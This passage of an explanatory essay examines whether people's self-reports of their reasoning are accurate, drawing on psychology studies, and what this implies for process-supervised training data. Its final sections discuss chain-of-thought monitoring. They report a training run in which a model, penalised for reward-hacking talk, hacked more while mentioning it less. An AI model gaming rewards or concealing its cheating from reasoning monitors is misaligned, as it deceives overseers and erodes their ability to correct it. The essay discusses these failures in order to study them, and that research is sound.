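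When people watched a replay of where they had looked and what they had clicked, they gave more information about their actions, strategies and own thinking than they did without a reminder. They didn't give more reasons based on how circuits work. This is plausible, because the replay doesn't show the principle behind a choice.

Earlier research had suggested that people say more about their reasons and strategies when looking back than when thinking aloud. *Uncovering the problem-solving process to design effective worked examples* (Van Gog, 2006) reports that thinking aloud instead produced more of both than unaided recall did. The less expert participants nonetheless seemed to dislike thinking aloud and to prefer the replay, although this comes from comparing only the five least expert people with the five most expert.

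*Uncovering video-based learning processes* (2026) reports a similar advantage for replays among people learning from videos. Replays of eye movements drew out the most information, and their advantage didn't reliably depend on how much people said they already knew. Replays may also suit tasks that people find hard to talk through as they work. *Uncovering cognitive processes* (Van Gog, Brand-Gruwel and colleagues, 2008) points out that thinking aloud is difficult when a task is very demanding or involves listening.

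All of these comparisons count how much people reported, but more information isn't necessarily more accurate, as the longer reports on addition suggest. In the eye-movement condition run by Russo and colleagues, students said more than people thinking aloud on three of the four tasks, but the instructions asked them to explain why they had looked where they did. Russo and colleagues call this request improper because it invites people to theorise. On anagrams, these students reported over 50% more final inferences than people who thought aloud, and some of the extra inferences may have been such theories.

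Guan, Lee and colleagues (2006) tested accuracy more directly in *The Validity of the Stimulated Retrospective Think-Aloud Method*. Participants used computer software in silence, then gave a prompted account of what they had done. The researchers compared these accounts with eye-tracking records from the task and found that people described the same objects they had looked at, in the same order. They judged the risk of fabrication low and found accounts of complex tasks as valid as accounts of simple ones.

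This is some of the best evidence in favour of reports given afterwards, because eye movements don't depend on what anyone says. But it covers only a narrow part of a report. If a woman says she looked at the price and then at the delivery date, researchers can confirm this from her eye movements, but they can't confirm that she was working out whether the parcel would arrive before a birthday. Guan and colleagues found that people volunteered inferences and strategies of this kind, and those remain unchecked.

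A reminder that shows events in order gives people some of the information they are asked to recall. A stranger narrating a recording of someone's screen would name most of the right objects in roughly the right order, without any memory of the task. Agreement about order is therefore weaker evidence of recall when people have a recording to follow than when they rely on memory alone.

### Writing up a trace from memory

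People who write reasoning traces for a dataset usually have the problem, and often the answer, in front of them. This most resembles the condition in which reports on addition grew. They can rework the solution and write out a complete series of steps, and the writer and the reader may both be unable to tell which steps came from memory.

If a problem took trial and error, a trace recalled afterwards will probably leave out many of the failed attempts. On anagrams, students thinking aloud made an average of 7.6 initial inferences per problem. Students who recalled their steps afterwards reported 2.2 if they saw the anagram again and 1.2 if they saw only their answer. A model trained to imitate traces like these would learn to go almost straight to the answer, and would see few examples of someone dropping an idea and trying another.

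Longer delays should make this worse. The students and children in these experiments typically reported within moments of finishing a problem that had taken less than a minute. Someone who spends an hour on a competition problem and writes it up the next day has to remember more steps for longer. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that this person would forget more, but none of these experiments compared short delays with long ones, so they don't show how much more. If the results on anagrams and addition are typical, the number of ideas a person tried may matter more than the number of minutes.

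Rough working should help in much the same way as a replay, but only with what the solver wrote down. If Mira had written 18 and 21 during her game, she would be more likely to include her false start. Her vague feeling about big numbers wouldn't be on the paper, and she would have to explain from memory alone why she multiplied 6 by 8. The replays in the circuit experiment didn't improve people's accounts of their reasons either.

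The request can also distort a trace. A general request, such as "Explain your method", encourages solvers to give one description for a whole set of problems, which would make them look more consistent than they were. Most of the children in the 1987 experiment switched between at least three methods. Including a sample trace in the guidelines carries a risk similar to that of leading instructions in arithmetic experiments. If the sample ends by substituting the answer back into the equation, contributors may report this check even if they didn't make it.

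Even the choice between writing and speaking may affect which methods appear in people's reports. In *First- and second-order reactivity to verbal protocols*, 99 fourteen-year-olds answered six questions on two occasions a week apart. Fifty-eight wrote down their answers and explanations, while the other 41 thought aloud and then reported their reasoning again. In the first session, the two groups' explanations showed a different mix of strategies. The pupils who wrote may have solved the problems differently because they knew they would have to set out their work, or they may have used the same methods but recorded the ones that were easier to put on paper. Comparing the explanations can't show which happened, because there is no other record of how either group reasoned.

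## When do people give reasons that were not theirs?

People who can't remember why they did something, or never knew, often give a reason anyway. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people mostly infer such reasons rather than recall them. On their account, someone explaining her own behaviour uses theories she shares with the people around her to think of possible causes, then reports the most plausible one as her own. For example, a guest who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may have asked herself why people generally enjoy parties, and used her own memory only to check that nobody she strongly disliked was there.

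Such a reason can be true, since people often enjoy parties because of the company. But the guest would be right only because the theory happened to fit her case, and she would still be confabulating by Bortolotti's definition.

Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know a good deal about their own minds, including what they are attending to, what they intend and the intermediate results of their thinking. Many lines in a reasoning trace are intermediate results, such as Mira's "six eights, forty-eight". Nisbett and Wilson's argument gives little reason to doubt that line, but it does give reason to doubt whatever she says about why she multiplied 6 by 8.

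### Stockings on a table

In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it. People also favoured the garment on the right in a study with 378 participants and four different nightgowns. The researchers discovered this effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the clothes.

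The stocking study shows that position affected the group's choices, but not which people it affected. Suppose 20 people chose the pair on the right, when 13 would have done so if position made no difference. Position would then account for about seven of the 20 choices, but no one could tell which seven. Nisbett and Wilson report only the ratio between the two end pairs, so readers can't work out how many choices position actually accounted for.

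A shopper who said that her pair felt softer may also have been right about what she noticed. If she handled the last pair more favourably, it may have seemed softer to her, and she would then have known the impression behind her choice but not what produced it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), in the journal *Philosophy*, argues more generally that sceptics confuse a decision process with its causes, and introspection with reasoning and looking back.

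This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't help much with collecting reasons for a dataset, because annotators who are asked "Why did you reject this step?" have to name the cause of a decision they have already made.

Ericsson and Simon replied that people in these studies had to report on things they had never attended to, so they could only infer an answer. This fits the stockings experiment well, but it fits less well with another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, in which 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that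 their mothers used it.

These students had paid attention to the word pairs, but probably not to the connection between a pair and their answer. When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. But for some answers no one reported an effect, and for others the students who reported one outnumbered those the pairs had probably influenced by more than two to one.

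### Would a stranger guess the same reasons?

If people infer their reasons from shared theories, a stranger with the same theories should guess the same reasons and be right as often. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read an application for a counselor job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five things: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her.

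Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how the factors had affected each rating. Observers, who had not seen the application, guessed how each factor would affect them. The researchers calculated a factor's true effect by comparing the average ratings of readers who had and hadn't encountered it. The table gives the correlations.

| Rating | Readers' reports with true effects | Readers' reports with observers' guesses |
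|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers were accurate about intelligence, but observers were at least as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

The low correlations are weaker evidence than they look because each is based on only five pairs of averages, one pair for each factor. With so few points, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Averages can also hide accurate individual reports. If the spilled coffee made some readers like the applicant more and others less, its average effect could be close to zero even if every reader described her own reaction correctly.

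Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, argued that several of the studies by Nisbett and his associates used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the counselor study and found clear evidence that readers had access to their own mental processes. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson define causes so that participants can't observe them. In the counselor study, for example, a cause is a difference between groups of readers, but each reader saw only one version of the file and couldn't know how she would have rated another.

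Further comparisons between participants and observers did not settle the dispute. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) says this line of research stalled, partly because researchers couldn't separate all the possible influences on what people reported.

The comparison still helps decide whether human reasons are worth paying for. If a stranger can guess them equally well, a language model may be able to guess them too, at lower cost. *Customer-R1* used a model to write shoppers' missing reasons, which put the model in the observer's position. Even an accurate guess from such a model would add no new evidence about human thinking, because it would come from the same shared theories.

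### What readers could check in 1977

Some of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence was unpublished when they described it, including the counselor study and an experiment on how people use a given figure as a starting point for an estimate. They also relied on what the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Philip Zimbardo told them about participants in earlier experiments. When they asked other researchers whether participants' reports correlated with their behaviour, only three said they still had the data and could supply the figures. All three correlations were close to zero.

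They described most of their own experiments briefly, often in a paragraph or two. The following year, Wilson and Nisbett (1978) published four experiments in *The Accuracy of Verbal Reports About the Effects of Stimuli on Evaluations and Behavior* and again concluded that reports were highly inaccurate.

Nisbett and Wilson also looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't show how often people are wrong in general. They admit that they were no better at predicting which influences would matter than participants were at reporting them. They also acknowledge that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that participants may sometimes have been right that something else mattered more.

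They also do not claim to have shown that people could never report accurately. They suggest that a proper test might involve interrupting people during a decision, telling them to watch their own thinking, or teaching them how.

### Defending a choice they did not make

In most of these experiments, researchers knew what had influenced a group but not what had influenced each person. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues got individual people to give reasons that were almost certainly false. They showed people two photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, and sometimes used a card trick to hand them the photograph they hadn't chosen. They then asked people why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than 26% of the swaps, and otherwise explained a choice they hadn't made. The researchers call this choice blindness.

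The researchers then collected a larger set of explanations. Eighty people each chose between two faces in 15 pairs, with four seconds per pair. They explained six of their choices, three of which the researchers had swapped. They detected 27.5% of the swaps.

Some participants might have been giving their real reasons for preferring the original face. But Johansson and colleagues point out that the explanations often fit the face the person was holding, and sometimes only that face. For example, a man might say he chose a woman because he loved blondes, when he had chosen the one with dark hair.

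The trick works partly because people rarely have cause to suspect that someone has switched their choice, so it is sensible to trust the photograph over a faint memory of a four-second decision. Similarly, if data-collection software displayed the wrong label and asked the labeler to explain it, the labeler might well assume that the label was their own and defend it.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, added a guided interview to the procedure. After an interviewer helped people describe how they had made a choice, they noticed more of the swaps. This suggests people can remember more about a choice than they report when simply asked why. But to notice a swap, they only had to remember which face they had chosen, so better detection doesn't show that the reasons they described were accurate. The method also requires a skilled interviewer,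 so collecting thousands of labels this way would be expensive.

### Could a careful reader spot the false reasons?

If false reasons sounded different from true ones, a dataset's owner could filter them out by hand or with trained software. Johansson and colleagues looked for such differences between 228 explanations of people's real choices and 163 explanations of choices that had been swapped without people noticing.

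The researchers used more than 30 measures. Someone making up a reason on the spot might hedge more, pause more, laugh nervously, give fewer details or use simpler language, so they counted signs of each of these, along with words that other studies had linked to lying. They also used software to compare the meanings of the explanations, based on which words tend to occur together in a million words of Swedish text.

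They found almost no differences between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones. When people talked for up to a minute, nouns made up 8.9% of the words in explanations of real choices and 7.8% in explanations of swapped ones. Positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%, respectively. Neither difference appeared in shorter explanations or in those from the 2005 experiment. With so many measures, chance alone would probably produce one or two differences of this size, and neither remained significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The measures were able to detect differences, since they revealed more than 20 between men's and women's explanations.

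A failure to find differences doesn't prove that none exist. We also don't know how many of the explanations of real choices were accurate. The two sets of explanations may sound alike because people can invent convincing reasons when they need to, or because they invent reasons for their real choices too. Either way, an explanation's fluency, detail or confidence is poor evidence that it is true.

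A filter for false reasons would be of limited use even if it worked as well as lie-detection software. Johansson and colleagues put the accuracy of such software at about 60% to 65% when it analyzes only the words. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reasons in a dataset are false, and a filter classifies 65% of both true and false reasons correctly. It would remove 65 false reasons and 315 true ones. The share of false reasons would fall from 10% to about 6%, but over a third of the true ones would be lost. The software's accuracy figures are for deliberate lies, and Johansson and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a filter this accurate for confabulations like the ones they collected.

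Checking the reasons for soundness wouldn't solve this, because it would leave in any reason that was correct but invented afterwards.

### Reasons for an answer already given

Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier that suggests people can be wrong about where their solution to a problem came from, as well as about why they preferred a face or a pair of stockings. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum, but most people couldn't think of this by themselves.

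When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging. People typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Maier then asked how they had got the idea, and many said it had just dawned on them. One psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord.

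Some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had shown to be useless. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not. Nisbett and Wilson take this as a reason to doubt even the people who correctly credited the real hint, since those people might have chosen it because it seemed plausible. But Nisbett and Wilson also note that this is only one problem, and that people may find it hard to talk about because it is spatial.

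Reasoning problems provide similar evidence. In 1975, Wason and Evans proposed that people's justifications for their reasoning are essentially rationalisations. In an experiment published the next year, they tested this by giving different groups different solutions to the same problem and asking each group to justify its solution as the correct one. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they had received, and were generally very confident in those reasons.

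These people hadn't found the solutions themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that people rationalise answers they have worked out. It is closer to the common practice of giving annotators a label and asking them to support it. If some of those labels are wrong, many annotators may still justify them confidently, and a model could learn from both the error and the argument for it.

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2015), participants solved reasoning problems, gave an argument for each answer, and then evaluated arguments about the same problems that were presented as other people's. One of these was their own. Among those who believed it was someone else's, 56% rejected it in one experiment and 58% in another. They were more likely to reject it if their original answer was invalid.

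Those percentages leave out the participants who said afterwards that they had noticed the trick. According to *Discover* magazine's article on the experiments, about half of the participants said this, and they tended to be the ones who had done well on the logic problems. If exactly half noticed, only about 28% of all participants unknowingly rejected their own argument. *Discover* also suggests that some of them may not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers.

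A person who later rejects their own argument may still have relied on it at the time. They may have reasoned badly, believed the result and seen the mistake only on a second look. But the experiments do suggest that people often accept weaker arguments from themselves than from others. This is a reason to have people label reasoning steps without knowing who wrote them, even when some of the steps are their own.

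### People who knew how they had chosen

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest recent evidence in favour of self-reports in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They ran five studies with 1,144 participants in total. In three of them, each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent or between two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The homes were hypothetical, but the films were real, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

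After the choices, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute and which methods they had used. The researchers compared these reports with mathematical models that they had fitted to each person's choices. In the most thorough method, a person weighs every attribute and adds up the results:

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here each x is how well the option does on one attribute, and each w is how much the person cares about it. Suppose a renter gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.8 for size and 0.3 for the kitchen, so its value is 0.66. Home B scores 0.5 and 0.9, so its value is about 0.56, and the renter chooses A. Someone who weighed the two attributes equally would choose B. Over 100 choices, differences like this let the researchers estimate both the weights and the method.

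The models also allowed for three shortcuts. People could base their choice on a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute they cared about, or note only which option was better on each attribute, not by how much. Only 40% of people used the thorough method. Morris and colleagues point out that earlier studies assumed everyone did, and so probably misjudged how well people understood their own choices.

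| Measure | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who reported their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Guessing would have identified the right method about 17% of the time, so people did well above chance. But in the studies on homes, nearly two-thirds got at least part of their method wrong. People were better at knowing what they cared about than how they had combined those considerations.

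In the other two studies, observers saw all of another participant's choices and tried to work out that person's weights and method. Morris and colleagues paid the observers more for more accurate answers, an incentive that the original participants didn't have. The observers were still less accurate about the weights, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices. They were also less likely to identify the whole method correctly.

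This meets the standard that Nisbett and Wilson set, under harder conditions, since Nisbett and Wilson's observers had seen only a general description. The result also surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for the weights in the studies on homes, and the average prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Their prediction that 36% of people would correctly report their method was almost exactly right.

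People can report their weights more accurately than an observer can without having watched themselves decide. A renter who has known for years that she hates small rooms could report a high weight for size without remembering any of the 100 choices. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested controlling for this by asking people for their weights before they start. Morris and colleagues didn't do so, but they found two pieces of evidence against prior self-knowledge as the explanation. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they were judging.

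The task may also have made self-knowledge unusually easy. Real homes and films don't come with a table of nine scores, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of attributes they have to notice for themselves. Participants were also told at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, although not that they would have to report it. However, the models assume that each person used the same weights and method throughout. If some didn't, the comparison may have underestimated people's accuracy.

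The accuracy of people's reports ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues measured reasoning ability, attention, experience and how insightful people thought they were, but none of these reliably predicted accuracy. A project therefore couldn't use these measures to recruit people who report accurately.

### Hidden influences and listed attributes

These findings conflict less than they first appear to, because the researchers asked about different things.

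| Study | What influenced people | Choices or solutions per report | How accurate the reports were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockings | Position on a table, which no one had reason to consider | One | No one mentioned position |
| Two cords | A hint that people saw but rarely connected with their idea | One | Fewer than a third mentioned the hint |
| Swapped faces | Features of the face they preferred, seen for four seconds | One | Most people explained the wrong choice |
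| Homes and films | Attributes listed on the screen | 100 | Good on weights, mixed on method |

People seem to report most accurately on things they deliberately considered. A renter comparing two tables has to look at size to use it, but a shopper can favour the stockings on the right without thinking about position. Attention doesn't guarantee an accurate report, though. People who chose between faces presumably looked at the eyes and hair, but many still gave false reasons when they were shown the photograph they had not chosen.

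The number of choices also matters. Someone who makes 100 similar choices has many chances to notice what she keeps looking for, and the researcher can estimate how much weight she gives each factor without relying on group averages. But those weights describe her general policy. A renter may be right that size mattered most to her overall and still give the wrong reason for choosing a particular home.

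Nisbett and Wilson themselves expected people to be accurate where a culture teaches explicit rules and gives feedback on following them. They noted that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could describe, at least roughly, how they weighed different kinds of information, and attributed this to training. Mathematicians also learn explicit rules, so they should usually be right about why they divided both sides of an equation by 2. But a project could find the same reason in a textbook, so these reports might add little. Reports about less standard decisions, such as which approach to try first, would be more informative, but fewer explicit rules cover those decisions, so the reports are less likely to be accurate.

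A person who labels hundreds of steps is in much the same position as the renters. She might say that she penalises skipped working more than clumsy notation, and researchers could check this against her labels. Her reason for rejecting a particular step is harder to trust as an account of what she thought, since anyone who examined the step could have given the same reason.

Labelers may also be influenced by things they wouldn't think to mention, just as shoppers didn't mention position. In PRM800K, for example, labelers could see the correct final answer. Knowing that a solution reaches the wrong answer might make them more suspicious of an unusual but valid step, and they could then sincerely attribute the low mark to something in the step itself. To test for this, researchers could show the same steps to some labelers with the answer and to others without it. If the two groups' labels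 differed but the labelers who saw the answer never mentioned it, their stated reasons would omit something that affected their labels.

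## Does a label have to be true of the person who gave it?

In mathematics, a label mostly doesn't have to be true of the person who gave it, because anyone who can follow a step can check it without knowing how its author thought. A person's actual reasoning matters more when a model should learn how to choose between approaches, when nobody can check the steps, or when the model is meant to predict people.

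### Derivations anyone can check

Suppose a student has to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. She works out the first few running totals (1, 3, 6 and 10), guesses a formula that fits them, and gets 5,050. Then she remembers a neater argument and writes that instead. The numbers form 50 pairs (1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on), each adding up to 101, so the total is 50 × 101 = 5,050. She didn't find the answer this way, but every line is correct and together the lines prove the result, so a process reward model should score them highly.

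Her true account, "It works for the first four totals, so it always works", would make a worse label because the inference is unsound. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at 40 it is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. If someone marked the student's inference as good because she actually made it and got the right answer, a PRM would learn to score conclusions drawn from a few cases highly.

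### Choosing what to try

Guessing from a few cases is often a good way to find a formula, though a bad way to prove it. The student's written proof leaves out the guess, so a model that imitates the proof gets no example of guessing. Mira's finished solution to the Game of 24 has the same gap. She has at least 24 possible first moves, since four different numbers make six pairs and she can apply four operations to each. The solution shows that 5 - 3 is a good first move but gives no information about the others, including 8 - 5, which she tried.

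This matters when a PRM guides a search. In one training method that Uesato and colleagues tested, a model writes 96 candidates for the next step, keeps the one with the highest PRM score, and continues from there. If the arithmetic in several candidates is correct, a PRM trained only on correctness labels has little basis for choosing among them. In early experiments, they also tried choosing after every step when testing finished models, and final-answer errors were 1 to 2 percentage points higher than when a reward model chose among whole solutions. One possible reason is that a step can be correct without bringing the solution closer to the answer.

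PRM800K contains little about how to recover from a bad step, because its labelers stopped labeling each solution at the first one. Lightman and colleagues chose this approach because it kept labeling costs down and made process supervision easier to compare with outcome supervision.

A "dead end" label can be correct even if the report behind it is false, though. If a program tries every continuation of 8 - 5 = 3 and finds that none reaches 24, the label is right whether or not Mira ever made the move. But the program can't show which moves a good player never considers, or why she drops one. This hardly matters in the Game of 24, because a computer can search the whole game. A computer can't search every option in mathematical research, so an expert's ability to ignore most of them would be well worth copying. If the expert's account of how she does this is invented, it could teach a model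 to ignore the wrong options.

### Verdicts without checkable steps

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* announced the results from PRM800K but left open how far they would generalize beyond mathematics. In medicine, ethics or the choice of a research project, a reviewer can often tell whether a reason is reasonable, but not whether it is enough to decide the case. The reason's credibility then has to depend partly on the person who gave it.

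Suppose a radiologist judges from scans whether lumps are malignant, and biopsies show that she is right 90% of the time. Her record is good evidence that the features she relies on help distinguish malignant lumps from benign ones. If she relies on a lump's texture but says she looked for an irregular edge, her record is not evidence that the edge matters. The validity of a mathematical derivation doesn't depend on its author's record, so the derivation is no less valid if the author found the answer another way.

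Her false reason could affect a model in two ways. First, the model might learn to use the edge. If texture and edge point to the same verdict in 90% of scans at her hospital, the model would match her verdicts 90% of the time there, but only 60% of the time at a hospital where the two coincide in 60% of scans. Second, the model might learn to use texture, because that predicts her verdicts better, and still write "irregular edge". Its verdicts would stay good, but a doctor who checked the edge before trusting the model would be checking something it hadn't used. Training on biopsy results could correct the wrong verdicts in the first case but wouldn't correct the misleading reasons in the second.

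Law is a partial exception. A judge's published reasons have to justify the decision to the parties and guide later courts, and a lawyer can assess them as arguments even if the judge decided on instinct. A model could therefore learn to draft judgments from sound reasons, even if the judge came up with them after deciding. But advising clients on how this judge will rule next time requires a model trained on labels that reflect what influences her decisions.

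### Moral principles that people could not state

People sometimes make moral judgments that follow principles they can't put into words. *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) measured how often this happens. On a website, 332 volunteers read 30 test scenarios and rated what someone did in each from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). In one scenario, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into the path of a moving boxcar. The man's body slows the boxcar and saves five people further along the track.

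Other scenarios each changed one detail. Jeff lets the man fall by not pulling a lever. Frank pushes him by hand. Dennis pulls a lever to divert the boxcar onto a side track and save the five, and the same lever also drops the man onto that track. Across 18 such pairs, people on average rated harm as worse when someone caused it by acting, used physical contact, or intended it as a means to a goal rather than causing it as a side effect. The difference was statistically significant in 17 pairs.

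The volunteers then saw up to five of their pairs again, side by side. They were reminded which case they had judged more permissible and had to justify the difference in their ratings. Cushman and colleagues counted a justification as sufficient if it named a factual difference between the cases that could account for the ratings. The table gives the results for 526 justifications, some of which fell into more than one category.

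| What made the harm worse | Sufficient reason | Unsure how to justify it | Denied any moral difference | Claimed a mistake or assumed extra facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting, compared with failing to act | 81% | 5% | 2% | 10% |
| Physical contact | 60% | 4% | 13% | 32% |
| Intending it as a means | 32% | 22% | 17% | 29% |

Some people may have had no principle to state. Cushman and colleagues asked people to justify their ratings only when the ratings fitted the principle, and a few ratings will have fitted by chance. Chance fits should be more common when the principle has a weaker effect. Ratings differed by an average of about 0.9 points for acting but only about 0.5 for intending harm as a means. But the average difference for physical contact was also about 0.5, and people gave a sufficient reason for that principle almost twice as often as for intending harm. The differences between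 principles in how often people gave sufficient reasons also remained when the researchers allowed for the size of the effect.

The volunteers had more help than most labelers would get, because they could compare two cases that differed in a single respect. A quarter had also studied moral philosophy. Even the 81% is only the share of justifications that offered a fitting reason. Cushman and colleagues acknowledge that people could have worked out the reason when asked, so their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it.

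A dataset of moral verdicts with people's stated reasons would therefore contain many verdicts that follow the means principle and few reasons that mention it. A model that imitated both would learn to judge Evan and Dennis differently and to give some other reason for the difference. Philosophers have discussed the means principle at length, so one of them could write in the missing reason. That reason would fit the verdicts, though the people who gave the verdicts hadn't stated it.

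Physical contact raises a harder problem, because many people could name it as a reason for their judgments but did not want to defend it. One volunteer admitted to having been "fooled" because pulling a line seemed more passive than pushing a man. A label that accurately described this person's judgment would teach a model a principle that the person rejects on reflection. The later opinion may well be better to train on if the model gives ethical advice.

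### Predicting people

A model built to predict people's judgments has to include the contact principle, whether or not those people would defend it. For this purpose, a label must be true of the person who gave it, and a sound reason that played no part in their judgment is an error. The same applies to a tutoring program meant to infer what a child understands. Some children solved 18 + 7 − 7 by a shortcut but said they had added and subtracted. A program that relied on their reports would predict a slow answer to the next such problem and might assign more practice in sums they had learned to skip.

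A model can sometimes learn to predict people from their choices alone. Their reasons help most when there are few choices to learn from. If a renter accurately says that size matters to her far more than the kitchen, the model learns something it might otherwise need dozens of her choices to infer. If she is wrong, her report could make the model's predictions worse.

A correctly stated principle may describe only the pattern in someone's judgments and not the thinking that produced them. Cushman and Young (2011) found evidence that the distinctions between acting and failing to act, and between means and side effects, influence moral judgment through mental representations that aren't themselves moral. Someone might therefore state the means principle correctly without describing how she reached her verdict.

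Some models have to predict what people will say, for example in a survey. One good training example for such a model would be the explanation from the student who memorised "ocean" and "moon", named Tide, and then said shechose it because it was the best-known brand. The label would only have to record her words accurately, whether or not they gave the real reason for her choice.

### What the safety case needs

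Researchers also favour process supervision because they hope it will make AI systems safer. Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought made this case in the essay *Supervise process, not outcomes*. Its central part, Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), argues that people can't fully specify what they want in the long run, so they reward a measurable substitute. A sufficiently capable system will eventually raise its score by tampering with the measurement if that is easier than doing the task. For some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy decades ahead, there may also be no outcome to measure in time.

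The alternative is to judge each step by whether it is the right thing to do. Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. They also describe how someone might find out whether iron supplements would help, by clarifying the question, searching for studies, discarding those that are badly designed or about very different people, and summarising the rest. They offer this as a rough procedure to follow, and their argument doesn't depend on either of them ever having chosen a supplement that way. For the small tasks that make up a larger one, they accept "human-like" demonstrations as well as human ones.

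Lightman and colleagues also claim that process supervision more directly rewards a model for following a chain of thought that people endorse. In PRM800K, labelers endorsed a step by approving it. A labeler can endorse a proof that she could never have found, but not one that she approves without reading. Endorsement therefore requires her to understand the step and mean her verdict, but not to have reasoned that way herself. The safety case depends on the steps being sound, so where labelers can recognise a sound step, it doesn't also need people's reports of their own reasoning to be accurate.

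Supervisors can't always check a step for themselves. Ought recommends process supervision especially for long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research, where steps are much harder to check than in school mathematics. A supervisor may therefore approve a step just because the argument for it is persuasive. An accurate account of how successful forecasters think would help to show which steps deserve approval, because their success is evidence only for the reasoning they actually use, just as a radiologist's record of correct diagnoses supports only the signs she actually uses.

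### When a model leaves out a step

A model's written steps also may not match the computation that produced its answer. The trace error rates that Uesato and colleagues report measure mistakes in the text. A low rate is good evidence that a student could learn from the solution, but it doesn't show that the model reached the answer by those steps. For this reason, Anthropic treats models' written reasoning cautiously when it investigates why they misbehave.

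The gap may widen. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with better basic training in predicting text are better at reasoning without writing anything down. OpenAI expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent.

Stuhlmüller and Byun's proposal partly addresses this. They would answer questions by training one network to write search queries, another to pick out relevant extracts and a third to summarise. If each network receives only the text that the previous one produced, the later steps actually depend on the written ones. But the work inside each network stays hidden, and Ought accepts that neural networks are always optimised for outcomes to some extent. It also expects strong pressure to train such systems as a whole, because that almost always improves the score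 on any single measure.

An accident at Google shows how feedback on written reasoning can make it less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task as intended, to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

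If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention would have grown from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the cheating increased.

This was one small run, not part of any model Google released. In a comparable run without visible thoughts, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in talk. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in hacking. Google cites the run as an example of why it avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning.

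The penalty was correct by a PRM's standard, since a plan to cheat is a bad step. More truthful labelers wouldn't have prevented the problem. A PRM applies similar pressure to every line it scores during reinforcement learning. That may be acceptable when the written solution is the product, as in a proof, but it is risky when people also rely on the writing to learn what the model is doing.

### Does it matter that models compute differently?

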